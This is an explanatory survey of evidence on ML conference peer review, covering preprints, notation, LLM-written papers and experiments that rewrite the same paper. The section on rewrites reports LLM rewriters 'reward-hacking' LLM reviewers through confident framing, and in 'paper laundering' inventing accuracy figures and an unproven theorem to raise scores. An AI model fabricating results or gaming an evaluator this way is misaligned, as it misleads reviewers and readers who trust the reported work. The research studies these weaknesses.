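The best estimate for ICLR is that being identifiable lowers a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by 3.4 percentage points, and other papers' chances by less. The effect could be larger for people with no institution, since most authors outside the top 25 institutions have one. Posting a preprint also often brings less benefit than authors hope. Only about one in fourteen reviewers had seen a preprint from outside ICML's top ten institutions, even though the conference had matched them to the paper's topic. An unknown author's preprint is unlikely to find many readers on its own,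 and for the same reason it is unlikely to reveal much to reviewers.

Authors can reduce the disadvantage of posting a preprint by giving the submission a different title and abstract, as Rastogi and colleagues suggest. They can also post later. Waiting until the reviews are in would protect the scores but not the final decision, where Ibrahim and colleagues found the gap. Waiting for the decision takes about four months at NeurIPS. If another group posts the same idea in the meantime, NeurIPS generally won't reject the submission because of it, since its 2026 rules treat papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous. It still expects authors to cite and discuss such work and, as far as feasible, to compare their results with it. If NeurIPS rejects the paper for other reasons, the next conference may count the rival preprint as earlier work.

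## Formal style, LLM-assisted writing and the scores of real submissions

Anonymous submission hides an author's name but not their writing style. Outsiders complain that reviewers treat notation and technical phrasing as signs of competence, so newcomers who haven't learned the field's style get lower scores regardless of their paper's content. Researchers have looked for this effect in the scores of real submissions. Those scores are good evidence of which papers do well, but they make it hard to tell why, because style, skill and subject tend to be correlated.

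### The complaint

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) recount that when Zachary Lipton was starting a doctorate, an experienced postdoctoral researcher advised adding equations to a paper. The postdoc was describing how reviewing works, not defending the practice. Lipton and Steinhardt agree that equations tend to persuade reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher.

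"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, borrows the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer to describe mathematics that impresses or obscures when it should clarify. One example is the spurious theorem, which makes a paper's experiments seem more authoritative without supporting its main claims. Steinhardt admitted that he had done this himself, in a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm his paper proposed.

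Their most famous example is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. Adam worked well in experiments, but the paper also included a theorem that it converges on convex problems, where any downhill path leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the theorem had little bearing on Adam's main use. People kept using Adam after other researchers showed that the proof was wrong.

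Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples from their own work and from researchers they admired, to avoid picking on students. They gave no counts, and they offered their explanations (a fast-growing field, too few experienced reviewers) as speculation. Their 2018 account of how reviewers behave is therefore informed opinion. The opinion was evidently familiar by 2023, when the spoof paper *From Zero to Hero* "proved" that admission to top conferences depends solely on how complicated the mathematics looks. The paper also presents software that makes any paper's equations more complicated.

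Outsiders' published complaints are often about formalities other than style. *NeurIPS isn't selecting ideas, it's administering obedience tests*, an independent researcher's post on a Google forum for AI developers, reports that four of the researcher's papers were rejected without review for lacking the required checklist. These rejections are not evidence that reviewers prefer form to substance, because no reviewer read the papers. *Open Letter* (2026) objects to arXiv's endorsement rule. Fujimiya (2025) does criticize the use of mathematics, asking in a personal blog post, *The dilemma of mathematification in machine learning*, how much of it is true and how much superficial.

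### What the notation is for

Formal statements make a paper's claims easier to check. If a doctoral student writes that her training method "converges quickly", a reviewer can't do much to test the claim. If she writes that after $T$ steps the error is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$ for every convex function whose slope stays below a stated bound, the reviewer knows where the claim applies and can refute it with a single counterexample. Notation also makes the precise claim shorter than it would be in words, which helps reviewers who have many papers to read.

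Lipton and Steinhardt accept this, saying that mathematics brings precision and clarity when authors use it correctly. One of their complaints is about too little of it. A well-known paper on why neural networks are hard to train relied on a claim from physics that sounded like a theorem, but the paper stated no theorem, and Lipton and Steinhardt couldn't work out exactly what the claim meant. Even the Adam case partly supports the reply, because the claim was exact enough for people to find the error in its proof.

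There is a little evidence that formal content helps readers. Raff worked out how long 90 successful attempts to reproduce papers' methods had taken. Papers rated "excellent" for readability were reproduced at 4.5 times the model's baseline rate, and those rated "low" at about a quarter of it. A more flexible model also linked faster reproduction to more equations, up to about five a page, and to more proofs, with the association levelling off at about one proof for every two pages. Papers with no equations took longer.

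In the simpler model, though, neither equations nor proofs had a clear effect, so the finding about readable prose is firmer. Raff attempted all the reproductions alone, and the readability ratings are subjective and could partly reflect how each attempt went.

A theorem's benefit also depends on somebody checking it, and reviewers miss many mathematical mistakes. An unchecked theorem may still earn its authors credit. The two sides can agree that good notation is useful, but they disagree about whether reviewers reward it beyond what it contributes.

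### Do equations go with acceptance?

Papers with more equations score only slightly higher at ICLR, which suggests that reviewers don't reward equations much. Jung and colleagues compared the number of equations in 8,586 papers from 2025 with reviewers' scores for contribution and found a correlation of 0.05, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in scores. For 2022 and 2023, when ICLR asked reviewers to rate novelty, the correlation between equations and novelty was indistinguishable from zero. However, they capped the count at ten per paper, so a paper with eighty equations was treated the same as one with ten. They advise authors to use equations, among other things, but a correlation of 0.05 is weak support for that advice.

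In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict a conference's decision from the paper alone. They began with features that a program can count, such as length, references and mathematical notation per thousand words. Their test sets contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so guessing would be right half the time. Using these features, the models were right for 61.1% of ICLR papers and 62.5% of machine-learning papers from arXiv.

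In the arXiv model, notation was the second-strongest sign of acceptance, after length. Its weight of 0.19 means an otherwise typical paper with notation one standard deviation above average would have about a 55% chance of acceptance instead of 50%. In the ICLR model, notation was not among the five strongest features in either direction, so its effect there was at most about three percentage points.

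The ICLR result deserves more trust because its rejected papers were actually rejected. In the arXiv set, "rejected" means that a paper uses a conference's template but doesn't appear in the proceedings, and some of those papers may never have been submitted. Also, many of the accepted arXiv papers are versions uploaded after review, which may include material that reviewers requested.

Konan and colleagues' best model for predicting ICLR decisions used page images and was right 68.3% of the time, against 66.0% for the version that read extracted text. When they shrank all the pages into a single picture, from which software could recover only about 30% of the text, accuracy was still 66.1%. A polished layout may well sway reviewers, or teams with time to polish their figures may also have had time to run better experiments.

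But on papers with middling review scores, the models did little better than chance, which is some evidence against the view that style decides close cases. If notation or polish consistently influenced reviewers and area chairs in those cases, a model trained on thousands of their decisions should have learned some of that preference. The models may be too weak to detect it, but a large and uniform preference for a certain look would be easy to learn.

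*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), a study of LLM use, also found that learning theory papers at ICLR 2024 and 2025 scored 0.38 points higher than papers on causal reasoning, its reference topic. No other area had as large an advantage. Learning theory papers consist largely of theorems, so the result fits the complaint that reviewers reward formal style. But theorists may also be gentler reviewers, or theory may attract better-trained authors, and in either case a newcomer would gain nothing by adding a theorem to an applied paper.

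Another approach is to study the reasons reviewers give. Fytas, Rizos and Specia (2021), in *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?*, used about 1,300 reviews of 427 ICLR 2017 papers to train a model that predicted each reviewer's recommendation from the words of the review. They then looked for the words that mattered most to its predictions. Some were names of fashionable topics, so they adjusted for each paper's subject, using its abstract as a stand-in.

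After the adjustment, the list of important words included "novelty", "carefully", "systematically" and "convince", with "readable" and "clear" slightly lower. Fytas and colleagues concluded that originality, soundness and clarity lead reviewers to recommend acceptance. "Theorem" was among the top 50 words only before the adjustment, but "theoretically" was among them afterward. The lists also contain "gray" and "tease", so individual words are weak evidence.

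Their causal reading assumes that only a paper's subject distorts the comparison, which they admit is a strong assumption. A more basic problem for the outsiders' complaint is that reviewers give respectable reasons for their judgments, so a reviewer who was impressed by equations would probably call the paper sound.

### Polished prose after ChatGPT

Until late 2022, a fluent technical style took years to learn, so reviewers could infer something about an author from it. An LLM can now produce that style in seconds. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested how this changed the link between style and quality. They used preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and flagged likely LLM use by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured the writing's complexity by sentence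 and word length. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024.

More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared for promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

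If LLMs had only made complex prose easy to produce, the link between complexity and review scores should have disappeared. The link plausibly turned negative because, among LLM-assisted papers, complexity partly measures how much of the text the LLM wrote, and authors who hand over more of the writing may also check less of the content. Kusumegi and colleagues say that complex LLM prose often disguises weak work, but their ICLR data suggest it does so poorly, since reviewers gave those papers lower scores.

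The claim that complex writing used to be a good sign doesn't hold up well at ICLR. Jung and colleagues found that from 2017 to 2023, papers that were easier to read did slightly better, with correlations of around 0.03 or less. In 2024 and 2025, papers with harder text did better, and so did papers with shorter sentences. Readability formulas count only sentence length and word length, so harder text with shorter sentences must have longer words. That looks like dense technical vocabulary in short sentences, a style outsiders would struggle to imitate unaided. The correlations are still small, 0.17 at most.

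By 2026, LLMs could run experiments as well as write prose. Raffel (2026), in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, describes giving a coding agent a few starting papers and a generic outline of how research works. After a few hours on a machine with graphics processors, the agent produced a plausible workshop submission. A plausible-looking paper, even one with experiments, is therefore weaker evidence of competence than it was in 2024.

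Presentation may already have become a less useful clue to decisions. All the systems that Konan and colleagues tested, including general-purpose LLMs, were much worse at predicting 2026 decisions than 2025 ones. Konan and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the new methods, benchmarks and reviewing norms that each year brings, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

Outsiders should benefit if reviewers learn to ignore polished writing. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors and reviewers may instead rely on the author's reputation and institution. Double-blind review limits this, except where a preprint reveals the authors' names.

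### What LLM-assisted papers scored

Sharma and colleagues collected over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, covering 2024 and 2025. The results for ICLR matter most, because the NeurIPS and ICML data consist mainly of accepted papers. To estimate how much of a text came from an LLM, they used a method that compares two sets of word frequencies, one from human-written abstracts and one from LLM paraphrases of the same abstracts. If $P$ is the probability of a sentence under the human frequencies and $Q$ its probability under the LLM's, the method finds the value of $\alpha$ for which the mixture

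$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

best fits the whole text. They counted a paper or review as LLM-assisted if $\alpha$ came out above 15%, and as human otherwise.

The threshold puts many papers written with an LLM in the "human" group, including those with an estimate of 14% and those that were heavily edited after an LLM was used. Only 3% of the 74,414 ICLR pairs included a paper classified as LLM-assisted, although Sharma and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of researchers used LLMs somewhere in their work. The comparison is therefore between papers with strongly LLM-like wording and all others. The method may also miss text from other models, because its word frequencies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

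These are the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it:

| | Paper classed as human | Paper classed as LLM-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Review classed as human | 5.12 | 4.15 |
| Review classed as LLM-assisted | 5.37 | 4.78 |

Human reviewers scored LLM-assisted papers almost a full point lower than other papers. Papers that ICLR accepted accounted for 20% of the reviews of LLM-assisted papers, compared with 32% of the reviews of other papers. Human reviewers also rated LLM-assisted papers 0.31 points lower on presentation, the same gap as on contribution and slightly smaller than the gap on soundness. These averages don't support the strong form of the outsiders' complaint, that LLM-written papers do better because they sound right.

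The table also seems to show that LLM-assisted reviews favour LLM-assisted papers. Scores in LLM-assisted reviews were 0.25 points higher than in human reviews for human-written papers, and 0.63 points higher for LLM-assisted papers. The 0.38-point difference hardly changed when Sharma and colleagues adjusted for research area.

The extra points that LLM-assisted reviews gave LLM-assisted papers mostly disappeared in a comparison of reviews of the same paper. Among the 10,945 papers with at least one LLM-assisted and one human review, the LLM-assisted ratings were higher by an average of 0.34 points for LLM-assisted papers and 0.24 points for the rest. The remaining 0.10-point gap is about a quarter of the original figure and not statistically significant.

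The explanation is that LLM-assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. To show this, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as a rough measure of quality. When the score in that review was 3 or lower, scores in LLM-assisted reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than in the remaining human reviews. There was no gap for good papers. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weak group and 2.2% of the group rated 8 or higher.

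A small amount of favouritism towards middling papers remains possible. In a regression on papers rated 5 or 6, the extra leniency was about half a point and statistically significant. It was also significant at NeurIPS 2025, at 0.18 points on a six-point scale. The same-paper comparison found nothing significant in any quality group, but it included only 131 LLM-assisted papers rated 5 or 6. The groups also match papers only loosely on quality, because one review is a noisy measure of it.

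Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers with no human involved. At ICLR 2025, its ratings exceeded those of human reviewers by 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers and by 1.62 points for others. This difference could arise without favouritism, because GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, so its ratings would exceed human ratings most for the papers humans rated lowest. The difference disappeared among accepted papers, which human reviewers rated more evenly.

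The same caution applies to the idea that human reviewers punish LLM prose. Among papers that the set-aside review had rated 3 or lower, the other human reviewers still scored LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than the rest. Sharma and colleagues call this a penalty, but noise in the set-aside review could explain it just as well. A good paper can get a 3 by bad luck, and if LLM-assisted papers are worse on average, more of their 3s are deserved.

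They also warned that ICML's 2026 policy of matching authors and reviewers by their preferred LLM rules could let in more weak LLM-assisted papers. ICML's own trial later found almost no difference in acceptance rates between the two rules. This is mildly reassuring, though the overall rate could stay the same even if more weak papers were accepted.

### Who uses LLMs

The one-point gap in ratings doesn't show how LLM prose affects a paper, because different people write the two groups of papers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that less experienced authors may use LLMs more and also produce weaker work for unrelated reasons. Their same-paper comparison solves this problem for reviews, since one paper can have both a human review and an LLM-assisted one. They can't make the same comparison for papers because no submission in the data has both a human version and an LLM-assisted one.

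A hypothetical conference shows how average ratings can mislead. Suppose that newcomers write a fifth of the submissions, with an average rating of 3.3, and established groups write the rest, with an average of 5.5. Suppose also that heavy use of an LLM raises any paper's rating by 0.3, and that 11% of newcomers and 1% of established groups use one heavily. The LLM-assisted papers would then average 4.19 and the others 5.10. That is close to the gap at ICLR, even though heavy LLM use raises ratings in this example. With other numbers, the same gap could come from an LLM that makes papers worse.

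Both parts of the example have some support. According to the title of a study by Liu, He and colleagues, cited in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025), AI-assisted writing is growing fastest among less established scientists and those from outside the English-speaking world. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that ICLR 2022 was more likely to accept papers with a seasoned author, meaning one who had published at ICLR before or was listed among the top computer scientists, than papers by first-timers. Nobody seems to have rerun the Sharma comparison with the authors' experience held constant, though ICLR's public records would allow it.

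Authors who aren't native English speakers have the most to gain from LLMs, and they do seem to be benefiting. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated how much researchers' output rose after they started using LLMs, inferring their likely first language from their names and institutions. On arXiv, output rose 43.0% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. On SSRN, the increases were 88.9% and 46.2%. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) also links more complex vocabulary among non-native authors to a relative rise in their yearly publications.

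These are increases in the number of papers, and an author can post more preprints without getting a larger share of them accepted. The arXiv figures also leave out the core AI fields, which Kusumegi and colleagues excluded so that the boom in AI research wouldn't distort the estimate. Researchers may also start using an LLM just when they have a lot to write, in which case the estimate attributes to the LLM papers they would have written anyway.

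An outsider with a sound idea but awkward English would benefit from knowing how an LLM rewrite would affect their paper's review scores. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that changes the prose and keeps the science fixed.

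## The same paper in different prose: rewriting experiments

In a rewriting experiment, an editor or an LLM rewrites a paper without changing its methods, data or results, and reviewers score both versions. The authors and the research are the same in both, so the average difference between the scores is the effect of the prose.

Rewriting experiments have several weaknesses. The rewriter may change a paper's claims as well as its wording. Reviewers are inconsistent, so an experiment needs many papers. Most importantly, nearly all the experiments on machine-learning papers use LLMs as reviewers, because an LLM can review thousands of manuscripts at low cost and has no memory of the original when it reviews the rewrite. These experiments are therefore good evidence about LLM reviewers but weak evidence about human ones.

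### Six kinds of rewriting

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, selected 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human rating. Two LLMs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each rewrote every paper in six ways, with one version for each that pushed the style up and one that pushed it down. This produced 2,880 manuscripts, and another 1,200 that combined or repeated the changes brought the total to 4,080. Five LLMs reviewed the originals and the rewrites on a scale up to 10, where 6 or more favours acceptance.

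These are the average changes in the overall rating compared with the original paper, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two sets of reviewing instructions:

| What the rewriter changed | Pushed up | Pushed down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: stress or mute the reported comparisons | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Novelty: bolder or more cautious claims | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Scope: broader or narrower framing | +0.136 | −0.289 | 0.425 |
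| Contributions: signpost them or work them into the narrative | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Technical language: more formal or plainer | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Vocabulary and sentences: more sophisticated or simpler | +0.017 | +0.006 | 0.011 |

Formality mattered much less than confident framing. The gap between formal and plain versions was less than a fifth of the gap between versions that stressed their evidence and versions that muted it, and fancier vocabulary made practically no difference. Plainer technical language didn't lower the average score, so with these reviewers an author could have written "the error shrinks as training goes on" in place of a stiffer phrase without losing points. Being modest about the work's novelty would have lowered their scores by about a third of a point on average.

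This counts against the outsiders' complaint about technical phrasing, but the experiment hardly varied the equations and theorems. A program sent back any rewrite that altered the citations, the figures or the mathematical blocks it could recognise, so the plain versions kept the original notation and the formal versions could not add theorems. The originals were also all papers that their authors had considered ready for ICLR. An outsider's paper with no notation might do worse than any version in the experiment.

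The effect of formality also depended on which LLM did the rewriting. The formal version scored about 0.17 points higher than the plain one when Opus 4.8 wrote both, and about 0.05 points higher when GPT-5.5 did.

Stressing the evidence may be more than a matter of style. Suppose a rewritten caption adds that a method beats its rivals on nine of ten datasets, which the table already showed. A hurried reviewer who missed this in the original has learned something true and relevant, so a higher score is reasonable. The penalty for caution is harder to defend. Bolder novelty claims gained 0.187 points and more cautious ones lost 0.353, so the LLMs penalised caution more than they rewarded boldness. They also didn't treat the changes as just presentation, since the versions with stressed evidence and bolder claims gained more on soundness and contribution than on the presentation score.

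Telling LLM reviewers to ignore style did not make their ratings less sensitive to it. Li and colleagues gave the reviewers strict instructions to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Ratings fell by 1.36 points on average, but the gap between versions that stressed the evidence and versions that muted it was 0.72 points, compared with 0.46 under the ordinary instructions. Other effects changed less, and the direction of the change varied by reviewer.

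Authors can't count on any particular rewrite to raise their paper's score. When the rewriters applied all six upward changes at once, Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points and GPT-5.5's gained 0.03. A second round by Opus 4.8 added more, and a third added little. One of the five reviewers, Claude Sonnet 5, scored rewritten papers about 0.2 points lower than the originals on average.

When a paper's first LLM score was very low or very high, that score predicted whether the paper would gain or lose points better than the rewriter's instructions did. With ordinary reviewing instructions, papers that an LLM had first rated between 1 and 3 gained 1.05 points when the rewriter stressed their evidence, and papers first rated 8 or more lost 0.19. Much of this is probably regression to the mean. A paper that gets a 2 from an inconsistent reviewer has often been unlucky, and a second reading would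 tend to produce a higher score. The gaps in the table avoid this problem because both versions of a paper share the same original score. Rewriting affected papers that human reviewers had rated highly at least as much as papers they had rated poorly.

### Confidence and fluent English

Li and colleagues mostly collected one review per manuscript from each reviewer, so their experiment can measure average effects but not the effect on a given paper. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested fewer kinds of rewriting on more papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half accepted and half rejected, in a confident style, a cautious style, the style of a native English speaker and the style of a non-native speaker. All the versions were grammatical, and six LLMs reviewed them.

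All six reviewers scored the confident version higher on average than the cautious one, by 0.1 to 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident version the higher score for 40% of papers and the cautious version the higher score for 6%, with ties for the rest. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 36% and 27%. Every reviewer gave the native and non-native versions almost the same scores, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

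The effect of confidence on scores is mainly a penalty for hedging. Hedges such as "may" or "appears to" occurred 1.5 times per thousand words in the original papers, 0.8 times in the confident versions and 13.6 times in the cautious ones. All six LLMs scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions and changed nothing else, all three LLMs they tested gave lower scores.

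A paper with nine times as many hedges arguably makes weaker claims and deserves a lower score. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to rule this out by instructing the rewriter to leave the scope and evidence of each claim unchanged. They also ran an automatic check of factual consistency, on which 1 is a perfect match with the original. The cautious versions scored 0.895, the lowest of the four, and the score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedges and boosting words. The check therefore counted some of the hedging as a change of meaning, and the LLM reviewers probably did too.

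The null result on English is more convincing than most because the researchers tested whether their method could find a bias. When they told three of the LLMs to give substantial weight to linguistic style, those reviewers favoured the native version (GPT-5.5 by 6.8 to 1), which shows that the two versions differed in ways an LLM could notice. But both were competent professional English, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a paper with real grammatical mistakes.

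It also shows that some LLM reviewers give unstable scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no overall preference between native and non-native English, yet for 22% of papers it put one version above the acceptance threshold and the other below it, favoring each version about equally often. When it reviewed the same ten papers ten times each, its scores for a paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, compared with about 0.5 for four of the other reviewers. A half-point rise in an LLM's score after a rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the rewrite improved the paper.

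### Rewrites that change more than the prose

Baumann and colleagues had LLMs rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers to raise their scores, a procedure they call paper laundering. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10 across 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two rewriters and three reviewers. Each rewrite took one automatic pass and cost about 25 cents.

The gain was larger partly because the task was different. The rewriter received the LLM reviewer's own review of the original, along with instructions to fix every weakness in it and aim for a 10. An author would run more experiments, but the LLM could only change the text. Baumann and colleagues read five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point and found that most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions, but some were fabrications. One paper had a new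 section of experiments with made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem with no proof.

The 0.45 gain did not come from prose alone, and nobody has measured how much came from content the LLM invented. It shows that an LLM reviewer may reward such content. The gain is risky for authors, since they are responsible for whatever the LLM adds to their paper.

This experiment appears to contradict Macharla Vasu's on hedging, since scores rose even though the rewriters added an average of 52 hedging words per paper and removed 29. But a net 23 words in a whole paper is far fewer than the extra 12 per thousand in the cautious versions, and the rewriters also added emphatic words and new material. A few uses of "typically" and "suggests" are probably harmless, or even look like scholarly care.

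LLM reviewers may also favour text that an LLM wrote from start to finish. In *LLM-REVal* (2025, later updated with 2026 models), Li, Gu and colleagues collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had an LLM system write a new paper on the keywords of each. These were different papers on the same topics, so this isn't a rewriting experiment. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, and the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper.

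Three LLM reviewers each gave the LLM-written papers higher average scores than the human-written ones, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the biggest advantage and showed them to people with graduate training in computer science, without saying who had written what. Two people judged each pair. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of the judgments and the LLM paper in 33.3%, and the rest were ties.

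With 15 pairs, this comes to 17 judgments against 10, a margin that could easily be luck. The human judges did not share the LLMs' preference, even on the pairs where it was strongest. This doesn't show that they preferred human work in general, because the researchers picked the pairs on which the LLMs were most likely to be wrong. In a third of the judgments, people chose a paper whose experiments nobody had run, which is a little alarming.

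In a smaller test, Li, Gu and colleagues compared versions of the same paper. An LLM polished human-written papers paragraph by paragraph without changing the reported results. Once it had polished 40% of the text, the average score had risen from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain of 0.25 is close to what Li, Wang and colleagues found for stressing the evidence.

LLM reviewers also favor some subjects over others. The *LLM-REVal* researchers paired papers about the failures and risks of AI systems with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same human scores. All three LLMs scored the papers about failures 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. The researchers speculate that training LLMs to be positive has biased them against negative content. If the pattern holds, an outsider who criticizes the field would start at a disadvantage that polishing the prose may not remove.

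### Human readers

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) is the best-known experiment on whether mathematics impresses people. Eriksson recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of former prisoners. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, containing an equation that made no sense in context.

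On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. The result depended on their training:

| Area of degree | Participants | Effect of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Machine-learning reviewers belong in the top row, where the effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. People cite this experiment as proof that equations fool reviewers, but it doesn't show that for this group. Given the spread of the answers, a benefit of more than about three points there is unlikely. The equation was also gibberish, which a reviewer with a mathematical education can spot. The same reviewer might well respect the spurious theorems that Lipton and Steinhardt complained about,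 which at least look correct, but Eriksson didn't test that.

Professional editing can improve experts' opinion of a paper. In *Writing matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2024) had papers by economics doctoral students professionally edited. Thirty economists each judged five original papers and five edited ones, without seeing both versions of any paper. According to the summary of an earlier draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Writing Matters* (2022), the economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. Papers that were badly written to begin with gained the most.

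This is the strongest evidence that prose affects human judgments of a whole paper, and it suggests that outsiders who write poorly have the most to gain from help. The size of the effect may not carry over to machine-learning conferences, because the economists spent less than eight minutes on each paper, according to Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024), and a conference reviewer should spend much longer. The editing also went beyond wording. According to Editing Research, a site at Brigham Young University, one editor worked on the structure, for example by reordering the introduction, before another polished the sentences, so some of the gain may have come from economists finding the main result in time.

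Human reviewers may care more about fluent English than LLMs do. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues that found the same scientific content got lower ratings when the English sounded non-native. The evidence was preliminary, and it covered only abstracts because the researchers had to rewrite each text by hand. If human reviewers do care more about fluency, LLM editing would help non-native authors more with human reviewers than with LLM ones, which is the reverse of what most discussions of AI reviewing assume.

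Miletić and Falk (2026) ran the closest human test of LLM editing in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*. They took passages from language-technology papers written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5 improve them, using prompts that colleagues said they used, such as asking it to polish the text. Twenty experts in the field rated pairs of passages and on the whole found the LLM versions clearer and more exciting, although their written comments about LLMs were negative. The experts read single paragraphs, mostly from introductions, and didn't decide whether to accept anything. Clearer paragraphs presumably help a paper, but the experiment didn't measure how much, or whether a reviewer who recognises the style would hold it against the author.

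Nobody appears to have published a trial in which human conference reviewers scored both a human-written paper and an LLM-rewritten version of it. The closest experiment under way is at NeurIPS 2026. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers randomly assign reviewers to work alone, with an LLM of their choice, or with a structured LLM tool. The experiment varies the help reviewers receive but does not change the papers.

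A conference could run the missing trial by repeating the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and having an LLM rewrite one copy of each paper. In 2021 the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers. If rewriting had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either copy, and the number of acceptances for the two sets of copies would typically differ by about √203, or 14 papers. That is 1.6% of 882, so a difference in acceptance rates of more than about 3 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. An effect as large as the one Feld and colleagues found would be easy to detect. Authors would have to agree, and some would object to a conference editing their work.

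### What a third of a point is worth

On ICLR's 2026 scale, 4 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 means marginally above it. A paper rated 6, 4, 4 and 4 averages 4.5 and will probably be rejected, since the average rating among accepted papers that year was 5.39. If one reviewer raises a 4 to a 6, the average becomes 5.0 and the reviewers are evenly split.

Review scores move in steps of two points, so a rewrite that adds 0.3 points on average can't raise every reviewer's score by 0.3. The simplest interpretation is that 15% of reviewers raise their score by one step and the rest keep theirs the same. If all the reviewers are LLMs, the chance that at least one of the three doubters raises their score is then 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. For an average gain of 0.45 points, 22.5% of reviewers raise their score and the chance is 53%.

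An even split doesn't guarantee acceptance, but if it raised the paper's chances by 30 percentage points, the rewrite would raise them by about 12 to 16 points overall. That is a large gain for 25 cents, and larger than any effect of authors' names that researchers have found at ICLR. It applies only to papers near the acceptance threshold. Several reviewers would have to raise their ratings for a paper with 2, 2, 4 and 4 to get in, and a paper with four 8s doesn't need the rewrite.

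If each reviewer has a 21% chance of being an LLM, as at ICLR 2026, and human reviewers don't respond to the rewrite, the chance of moving at least one doubter falls to 9% for the smaller gain and 14% for the larger one. The rewrite is then worth 3 or 4 percentage points. A gain with LLM reviewers helps an author only to the extent that LLMs write the reviews or influence the people who write them.

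The true figure could be higher or lower than this estimate. Many human reviewers consult an LLM before they write, and some of its bias towards confident abstracts may carry over into their reviews. The gain should be smaller at a conference that forbids this, though some reviewers break such rules. Human reviewers also respond to the prose directly, perhaps sometimes unfavourably. They gave low scores to LLM-sounding papers at ICLR, but the wording may have had little to do with it.

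Baumann and colleagues also argue that the LLM results matter even while LLM reviewers are a minority, because LLM reviewers agree with each other more than human reviewers do. In their sample, the scores of two LLM reviewers for the same paper had a correlation of 0.49, against 0.14 for two human reviewers. Authors have little to gain from tailoring their style to human reviewers, since a style that pleases one may annoy another. But a style that pleases one LLM will probably please the others, so the benefit of writing for LLMs grows with every review they write.

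## Who may submit: entry rules at arXiv and the conferences

LLMs have made papers faster and easier to produce, but volunteers still have to look at every submission, so arXiv and the conferences have tightened their rules on who may submit and how often. The rules set out what an author must do to submit, but it is harder to tell who gets shut out, because arXiv doesn't release its records of the papers it declines.

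### How endorsement and moderation work

An author submitting to an arXiv subject area for the first time needs one endorsement. When the author starts a submission, arXiv emails them a link to forward to a possible endorser. Endorsers must have a certain number of papers in the same area that were submitted between three months and five years ago. The number varies by area, but arXiv says that anyone active in a field for a few years should qualify.

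arXiv tells endorsers that they are not doing peer review. They should know the author personally or see the paper, and check that it suits the subject area, but they don't have to read it closely or confirm that it is correct. arXiv can suspend anyone's right to endorse, so vouching for a stranger carries a small risk and no reward.

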